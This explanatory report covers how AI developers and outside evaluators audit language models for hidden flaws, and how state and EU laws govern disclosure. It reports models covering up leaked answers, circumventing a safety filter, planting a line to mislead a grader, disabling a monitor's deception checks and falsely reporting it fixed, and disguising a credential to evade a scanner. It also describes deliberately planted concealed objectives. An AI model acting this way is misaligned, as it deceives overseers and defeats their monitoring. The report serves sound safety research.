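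Anthropic examined the start of each Mythos Preview turn in its automated audits for signs that the model was aware of being tested, after removing transcripts that openly mentioned testing. It found no signs in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and awareness in 7.6%, most of it unstated. About 29% of conversations had at least one turn that showed awareness. In roughly 2,700 turns of real coding work by staff, Anthropic found unstated awareness in only seven.

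Anthropic considered 29% low enough, together with its other evidence, to believe it understood the model's behaviour reasonably well. The steering results support this better than the percentage. Suppressing evaluation awareness in an early version moderately increased misaligned behaviour, but the rate stayed below that of an unsteered Opus 4.6, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

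### Breaking rules and covering up

Staff use and monitoring had already exposed Mythos Preview's reckless actions, so looking inside the model mostly added evidence about how it represented them. In one session, an early version was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. Anthropic found no worrying features active when the model wrote the search, which suggests an accident, but features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked number and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. It had written openly that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a careful reader could have caught the cover-up from the transcript alone.

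Different interpretability tools can lead to different conclusions about what a model represents. When a safety filter blocked Mythos Preview from giving a program dangerous permissions, the model planned a way around the filter. Features for policy violation and secrecy became active, but the written explanations described the model as treating its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as registering the circumvention of a check, not as showing that the model represented this as wrong. That interpretation is plausible, and it makes it risky to conclude from one feature that "the model knew it was cheating".

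During a training task, Mythos Preview wrote a script using macros, which its instructions forbade, and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top. Written explanations of the model's activations described the line as a trick to mislead a grader. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning caused the model to write the line. In a similar case, Anthropic's sparse autoencoder showed no feature related to graders, possibly because it had never learned one.

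Understanding this behaviour has not eliminated it. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, again describes the model occasionally taking reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic again found internal signs that the model was aware it was overstepping.

### Searching without a suspicious transcript

In most of these cases, someone noticed odd behaviour and then examined the model's internals. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic also started from the internals to find behaviour to examine. It chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and sampled transcripts during post-training. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation ranked in the top 1% of a comparison set. If the samples resembled the comparison set, 100,000 transcripts would produce about 1,000 flags for each feature. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts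 and filtered out the uninteresting ones, and people read the most concerning groups.

This search picked out a case in which a training task required the model to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead, while a feature that Anthropic labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The solution was valid, so a check of the final result would probably have passed it. Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally. A person reading the transcript would have seen the model empty the files, but the feature gave someone a reason to read it.

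Auditors can also compare versions of a model saved during training and look for the features whose activity changed most. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this comparison showed a sharp rise in evaluation awareness during alignment tests. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic found no particularly concerning changes. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic presented its white-box analyses in a section on the reliability of the rest of its alignment assessment.

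### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The monitors that OpenAI has described in most detail read a model's chain of thought. In an experiment on o3, OpenAI and Apollo Research also edited that reasoning, which an ordinary customer can't do. Neither method would detect a suspicion if the model never wrote it down.

In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o to give wrong answers in narrow subjects and found that it became harmful in unrelated ones. They used a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations to trace much of the change to a feature associated with toxic characters. Because the researchers had caused the problem themselves, they were studying a known flaw rather than searching for a hidden one.

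Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple probes at recognising harmful requests, and it gave further work on the autoencoders a lower priority. The company has also released sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models, which outsiders can study without access to Gemini. This research doesn't show how much either company looks inside a model before release, so it is a poor basis for ranking the two against Anthropic.

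### Should outsiders get the same access?

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because black-box tests can no longer support strong claims about deception. It says evaluators should assume that models are always aware of being evaluated and that this always affects the results. Safety training may also stop a model from expressing a harmful goal without removing the model's internal representation of that goal, and Apollo expects training to disguise a model's words more easily than its activations.

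Apollo wants outside evaluators to get the model's raw chain of thought and activations, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also asks for an interface that lets them reduce the model's awareness that it is being evaluated, if the company already does this internally. In general, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should have access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

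Apollo's own experience with Opus 4.6 is a good argument for this. Apollo received one version on January 24 and another on January 26. It saw no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little from the results without substantial further experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic's staff could suppress the same model's awareness of being tested and measure the effect. However, Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it tests models for developers.

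A company's main reasons to limit access are trade secrets and security. A rival could train its own model on leaked chains of thought, and people could use a version without safeguards to cause harm. A natural language autoencoder is especially hard to share because its verbalizer starts as a full copy of the model, so letting outsiders run it on their own computers would come close to giving them the model. Anthropic also keeps many of its audit scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data and teach later models to recognise them. The same concern could apply to scenarios shared with outsiders.

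Apollo Research thinks that isolated test environments could protect secrets and models, but says researchers still have to work out the technical details. The risk also depends on the kind of access. Through a steering interface, an evaluator could change how strongly the model represents that it is being tested and read its answers without handling its parameters. The evaluator would have to trust that the company's steering worked as described and could check this only partly, for instance by requesting meaningless steering directions as a control.

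Outsiders would need more time as well. Apollo received its first version of Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the release, and expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop.

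## How often do auditors find flaws planted on purpose?

Anthropic's audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have no known success rate, but trials with planted flaws do. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an early trial, from March 2025.

### The 2025 auditing game

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI that scores the chatbot's answers after learning to imitate human ratings. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot could learn to exploit them. For the trial, one team at Anthropic invented 52 such mistakes, such as giving high marks to any recipe containing chocolate. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written documents that described these mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

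The team left the other five mistakes out of the model's practice to check whether it would exploit them anyway. It did, and it also exploited new ones that it learned about only during testing. Putting chocolate in an omelette and being reluctant to recommend doctors have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly like both, so the best explanation is that the model had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. At first it admitted this freely, so the team trained it never to do so, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

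Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what the first team had done to it. Only three could search a sample of its training data. The teams' access to the model also varied. After exploring the model freely, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list other things the model did for the same reason.

The teams chatted with the model and listed its odd behaviors. They asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of a private note in which the model reminded itself what not to mention, and when the model continued the note, it sometimes mentioned reward models. Some teams used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious features.

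Three teams succeeded, and the one without training data failed. The successful teams all found the few documents that described the reward models' mistakes. They could then get the full list by reading the documents or by asking the model what it knew about the subject. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes, by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and browsing the active features until one led to the documents.

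Anthropic later put the same sentence into a search tool that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning, and it found the documents equally well, so this result doesn't show that the sparse autoencoder extracted a secret from the model. The autoencoder did better than the search tool when the auditor started from a symptom, such as a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching the training data for that recipe only brings up more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote such a recipe included some for reward models' mistakes, and switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

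Access to training data therefore explains much of the success, but four teams are too few to show exactly how much. If one team failed by bad luck, there was a 1 in 4 chance it would be the team without data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and notes that a real flaw may not have a handful of documents that explain it. One reader of the forum version worried that the methods would fail on a flaw that arose during reinforcement learning, when a model learns from rewards and may never be trained on a description of the flaw. One of the researchers agreed that the explicit documents were plausibly important to every technique they had tried.

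### The same model without its training data

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the 2025 game. They wanted to see whether a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English, could reveal the motive directly. They trained the autoencoder on general text without the invented documents.

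Anthropic reports that the auditor found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of runs when it had this tool but no training data. Without the tool, it succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and ran the tool on the answer. The tool's output described the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text had features for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting the 52 behaviours.

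The improvement is real, but the auditors had some help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier research had found a reward-model feature there. When they trained the tool on a layer two-thirds of the way through, as they did for Opus 4.6, its output mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This seems reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it makes the results harder to compare with earlier trials.

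Running the auditor many times raises the chance of getting at least one correct report. If each run has a 13% chance of success and the runs are independent, 16 runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one. But on average only about two of the 16 reports would be right. Here a grader who knew the answer picked out the correct reports, whereas in a real audit someone would have to work out which ones to believe.

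More evidence did not always help the auditors. Those who could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, often found them almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. Auditors who could search all the training data did worse. They tended to assume that the problem came from a later stage of training and looked there first.

### AuditBench

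The 2025 game tested one model with one secret. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, allows much broader comparisons because it contains 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in nearly every conversation, while others need a trigger. For example, one model praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it but treats other people normally, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when the context suggests that it is generating training data.

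Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 example conversations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the assistant had shown the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before concealment training, the models trained on examples confessed on about 9% of test prompts and those trained on documents on about 51%. The lighter concealment training used confessions that another AI had rewritten so that they no longer revealed the behaviour. The stronger training also taught the models to avoid the original confessions, which reduced the rates to about 1% and 2%.

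The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under test and change that model's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 settings it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. Each setting had 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models.

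| What the investigator had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
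| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, an auditor gives the model raw text to continue, without presenting it as a conversation. Auditors using this technique with a helper found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with lighter concealment and 82.6% on those with stronger concealment. The overall rate was 58.0% and the four training groups are the same size, so the rate on models trained from examples must have averaged only about 31%. A model that learned about itself from documents may reproduce their contents when it writes a document, which would explain the gap.

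White-box tools helped mainly with the easiest group, document-trained models with lighter concealment, where the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on example-trained models with lighter concealment, and they did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat alone on models with stronger concealment. The hardest group was example-trained models with stronger concealment, where the average success rate across all settings was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone on this group, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

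The results behind these averages differed greatly between some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation but showed this only when discussing specific laws. On its document-trained, lightly concealed version, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, because features about AI governance gave the investigator a subject to ask about. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, raised it to 14, and two of the helper-based black-box tools each raised it to 15.

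No white-box tool exposed the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. A black-box method, having the model write the user's messages, exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, like those in its training examples. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite a separate 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough for human teams to identify deliberately underperforming models.

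The scoring was generous in one respect, because an investigator could succeed even if nine of the ten guesses were wrong. AuditBench also can't measure false alarms properly, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. An investigator who reports a flaw in every model would look better on this benchmark than in practice.

### Why good evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour, regardless of whether an investigator could use it. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the success rate, partly because the investigator often ignored them. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have used anyway. The helper versions used the same techniques but automatically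 tried many prompts, which explains most of their advantage.

Other tools misled the investigator. Steering towards honesty sometimes made a model admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigator spent its limited effort checking them. Petri's default scenarios mostly offer a model chances to commit serious sabotage, which was not among the 14 behaviours. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone. They found a model's excessive concern for animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without Petri. But they found another model's habit of giving in to users who were wrong in 41 runs, compared with 17 without it.

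An investigator can see the right evidence and still fail to form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the known tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming competitions, a good clue, but the investigator then asked generic coding questions. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. Petri's summaries described this, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

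A more capable investigator would probably make better use of this evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow. So the disappointing white-box results may partly reflect Haiku 4.5's limited ability to use the evidence. But a developer can't assume that its own investigators do better without testing them on models whose flaws it already knows.

### An audit of open saboteurs

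AuditBench used an automated investigator, but Anthropic's pre-release audits also rely on people. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the company's usual procedure on five models based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three of the models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and the other two were harmless.

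To make a saboteur, researchers instructed a model to damage Anthropic's work and let it plan in private notes. They then deleted the instruction and the notes and trained a new model on what remained. They also trained one saboteur on documents describing a Claude that had turned against Anthropic over serious safety violations. During the audit, a model was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor. It made the functions that looked for deception return nothing, then reported that it had fixed the monitor.

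An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He got all five right, putting the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

The automated auditor's overall scores and report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor nearly always noted the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of them. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and the scores for bizarre behaviour were especially useful. The saboteurs were harder to spot because even the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. If the harmless models had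 behaved as well as the public Sonnet 4.5, the automated scores would have been enough.

Five models are too few to give a reliable detection rate. An audit with only a 37% chance of catching each saboteur would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and an audit with a 78% false-alarm rate would clear both harmless models about as often. The result does suggest that the procedure can catch a model that makes no effort to hide, including one that rarely commits blatant sabotage outside Anthropic's own work. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that a model would be much harder to catch if its sabotage looked like honest mistakes or if it behaved well whenever it recognised an audit.

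### Are planted flaws easier to find than real ones?

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. The planted flaws in these trials came from narrow training aimed at one behaviour or motive, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. A flaw that emerges gradually from many kinds of training may be more diffuse. Some planted flaws are also described plainly in the training data, so the model can repeat the description and an auditor can find it. Finally, the auditors in the 2025 game knew that something was wrong with the model, whereas an auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

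In other ways the planted flaws may be harder to find. The 2025 game and AuditBench both trained their models not to confess, and AuditBench did so using the kinds of prompts that had previously extracted confessions. Developers don't normally train a commercial model to deny a particular flaw, although they might do so by accident if they penalised what it wrote in its reasoning. AuditBench's investigator also had to stop after 25,000 tokens, which is far less effort than the hundreds of hours of expert work in a real audit.

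Training can also damage a model in ways that make its flaw harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found this in *How to Train Your Model Organism* when they examined two earlier collections of model organisms, which are models with planted flaws. One collection contained small models that followed a hidden rule, for instance about whether to buy a car. Because they had learned to answer only yes or no, some couldn't explain their decisions when asked. An auditor could easily mistake this damage for successful concealment.

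Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models on pairs of better and worse answers instead of only on the answers they wanted. The new versions stayed closer to the original model. The logit lens shows the words that a model's intermediate layers favour, and it tended to improve more at revealing a model's rule the more that model's general abilities recovered. In the second collection, it also worked better on models that had kept their general knowledge through training.

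They then planted medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model. The biased versions tended to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommend aggressive treatment for young patients or choose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated 163 models that reliably showed one of these biases. It had the most success with race and the least with age. All three white-box tools improved its results on race, but steering the model towards honesty worsened its results on age.

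In this study, biases were sometimes easier and sometimes harder to find in models that had stayed closer to the original. Among race-biased models, those that had kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more about the bias, both in their written reasoning and in a white-box reading. Among gender-biased models, those that had kept more of their general chat quality revealed less about the bias in the white-box reading. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that preserving a model's abilities causes either effect.

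They also suggest a way to make planted flaws more realistic, by averaging the parameters of the flawed model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) × W₀ + q × W₁

The flawed model's parameters can be mixed with the original model's, where q is the flawed model's share. For one age-biased model, the bias was as common at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, while other measures moved back towards the original model's. The bias became too weak for the test only when q was 0.6 or below. A mixed model avoids some of the obvious damage, but someone still chose its flaw and trained it in.

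A developer therefore can't treat AuditBench's 58% as the chance that its next audit will catch a real flaw. It also can't apply a standard correction for realism, because whether the figure is too high or too low seems to depend on both the flaw and the training. The comparisons between tools are more useful, especially the finding that helper models made black-box techniques much more effective. But the ranking of tools changed between AuditBench's training groups, so a tool should succeed on several kinds of planted flaw before a developer relies on it.

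### What Anthropic expects of its tools

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain a model's mechanisms completely by breaking them into understandable parts. The team now concentrates instead on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of misbehaviour and monitors that read activations.

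Black-box monitoring may get worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitors. The team also has more misbehaviour to investigate, including hacking aimed at real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted.

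## What must companies disclose by law, and when?

California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish a safety plan, issue a report with each new model, submit private summaries of some risks and give notice of the most serious incidents. No American state requires developers to read their models' activations or test their auditors on planted flaws. California's SB 53 came first. Its main duties took effect on January 1, 2026, according to a July 2026 guide in the National Law Review, and the other two states have since copied much of its wording.

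### Who has to comply with SB 53

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. The law can therefore apply before a model is finished. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company whose gross revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of companies covered at roughly five to eight. A start-up with a huge computing budget but revenue below the threshold would be exempt from the heavier duties, however capable its model.

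Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

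- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Many hidden flaws are much less serious than this. If the developer of the hypothetical coding agent found that it deletes failing tests, the developer could probably leave that out of everything it publishes and still comply, unless it had connected the behavior to a possible catastrophe.

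### The plan, the release report and the private summaries

A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews its assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also address the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

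Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need only list the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

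A company may publish this report at the moment of release, so outsiders are not guaranteed time to read it before customers start using the model. The statute also does not let the state delay or block a release because of what the report contains. Companies may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

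Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This is the only routine disclosure from which a government could learn about a model before outsiders can use it, but it could easily come too late. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was in internal use for six weeks. If a developer files every 13 weeks, the chance that a filing date falls within a six-week period is a little under half.

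### What counts as a critical safety incident

Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident". The law has four categories:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or unauthorised modification or exfiltration of those weights, resulting in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Death or bodily injury caused by a loss of control over a frontier model.
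4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena point out that New York and Illinois define the term identically. The definition has gaps. For example, the theft of a model's weights would not fit any category if nobody got hurt.

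The deception category matters most for hidden flaws because it is the only one that can apply before a model causes harm. It applies only if the model deceives its developer, not just a customer, and the deception both undermines the developer's controls or monitoring and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely.

The exception for evaluations covers deception that testers set out to provoke. Without it, a team that staged a hundred scenarios to see whether a model would trick its monitor might have to report each deception, which would give the company a reason to stop running such tests. But if a model unexpectedly deceives its developer during a test designed to elicit something else, such as hacking, the developer may still have to report it. Arnold and Llerena read the clause this way, although they think the point is arguable.

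The case of OpenAI's long-horizon model shows how hard the reporting conditions are to meet. During internal use, OpenAI caught the model disguising a credential to get past a security scanner. This looks like deception aimed at the developer's controls, and OpenAI had not staged the task to provoke it. But it is hard to argue that one disguised credential shows a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often needs the kind of information a reporting law is supposed to produce before it can tell whether an event shows increased risk.

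A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. The public can also file reports. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary for the legislature and the governor, without naming companies.

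### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 forbids a developer from retaliating against certain employees who report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

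Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made a report every month and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused. This could help when a finding isn't passed up to the company's leadership. But the special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who finds a flaw may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

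The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller developers. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $1 million on computing in less than 15 minutes, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

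### New York, Illinois and the European Union

| Law | What companies disclose | To whom | Before or after release | Outside check | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, release report, internal-use summaries, incidents | The public gets the framework and release report; the Office of Emergency Services gets the rest | Release report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | None required | Since January 1, 2026 |
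| New York, RAISE Act | The same, plus ownership and contact details | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Release report by release; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 | None required | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as New York, plus audit results | The public; the state emergency agency and attorney general | Release report by release; incidents within 72 hours, or 24; audit every year | Annual independent audit | From January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
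| EU, AI Act with code of practice | Safety framework, model report, serious incidents | Mainly the EU's AI Office | Model report normally by release; incidents afterwards | The code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026, under the Act as passed |

New York's legislature first passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have banned the deployment of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, then signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier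 AI Developers* (2026). They removed the ban and set the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version also has no whistleblower protections and requires no outside audit.

New York is stricter than California in some respects. Under the amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026), the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. If staff saw the evidence but did not recognise its importance, as happened with the message board that OpenAI's agents used in June, the company would find it harder to argue that the 72 hours had not started. The state office can also write rules requiring companies to report or publish more, and it can pass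 summaries of internal-use risks to other government bodies. California's statute expressly allows such sharing only for incident reports and employees' disclosures.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties begin a year after the rest of the law, so the first audits are at least 13 months away.

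The EU's AI Act has a wider reach. Its stricter rules start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires companies with models above that threshold to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. One death, or serious harm to one person's health, can count as a serious incident. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. Brookings considers SB 53 stronger on transparency because it makes companies publish their frameworks. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena described enforcement of the Act as still to come, though the Commission had received a report about the German wiki by September.

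### Has federal action displaced the state laws?

State AI disclosure laws apparently remain in force despite a federal challenge. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't override a state statute by itself; that would take an act of Congress, a valid federal rule or a court ruling. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) was still advising California on how to implement SB 53.

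The state rules remain under pressure. In late September, heads of AI companies met Trump and endorsed a plan that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements, which could also replace the state rules.

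SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California can also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York has a similar provision but would still require copies of the reports.

### Which duties could make a company look for flaws?

Most of the state duties only require a company to report what it already knows. California's deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report one. The transparency report summarises assessments the company carried out under its own framework, and whistleblower protection helps someone who has already seen a problem.

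The framework is more likely to make a large developer search for flaws, because the developer has to follow what it publishes. If it promises that outside experts will test every model for two weeks, cutting the test to two days would be a violation. The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use. These requirements partly answer Arnold and Llerena's objection that a company could avoid reporting risks by not assessing them, because the company would have to break its framework or publish one that described little or no assessment.

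But the company decides what to promise. SB 53 sets no minimum number of tests or days of testing, and no standard for how closely the tested model must resemble the final one. It doesn't require companies to examine activations or use an outside tester. It also gives them a reason to be vague, since the attorney general can more easily prove that a company broke a promise of two weeks of testing than a promise of "appropriate testing". New York tries to limit vagueness by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, but it sets no minimum for testing.

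These omissions were partly deliberate. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. The Future of Privacy Forum found that SB 53 dropped them, along with requirements to disclose testing. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the resulting approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while governments verify their claims. This approach is sensible while the field lacks settled tests, because a bad test written into law could be hard to remove. But it allows two companies to comply even if one has searched far harder for flaws than the other.

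The ban on false statements gives companies another, weaker reason to look for flaws. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that publishes a claim of low risk without having tested for it might struggle to show that the claim was reasonable. But a company whose modest tests all came back clean could probably rely on the exemption, even if a better test would have found a flaw.

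Illinois's audit could expose a company that skips the tests it promised. How much further the audit goes depends on how auditors read the law. Crowell & Moring says the audits examine model risks and mitigations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires the auditor to check whether the company complied with its duties and to assess its internal controls. It gives the auditor unredacted documents but doesn't explicitly require the auditor to test the model.

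The EU comes closest to requiring companies to look for hidden flaws. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models, and the code of practice asks signatories to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. Neither specifies how many tests to run. Still, a regulator in Brussels could fault a company for failing to look, while California's attorney general would generally have to show that the company had broken its own framework, missed a filing or misled people.

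### California's new laws on auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws that could make outside checks easier to arrange. Neither obliges a frontier developer to have one.

SB 813, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, creates a voluntary system of independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the state's Government Operations Agency will run the system, and the requirements will cover the organisations' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. The agency will also convene working groups to identify safety standards.

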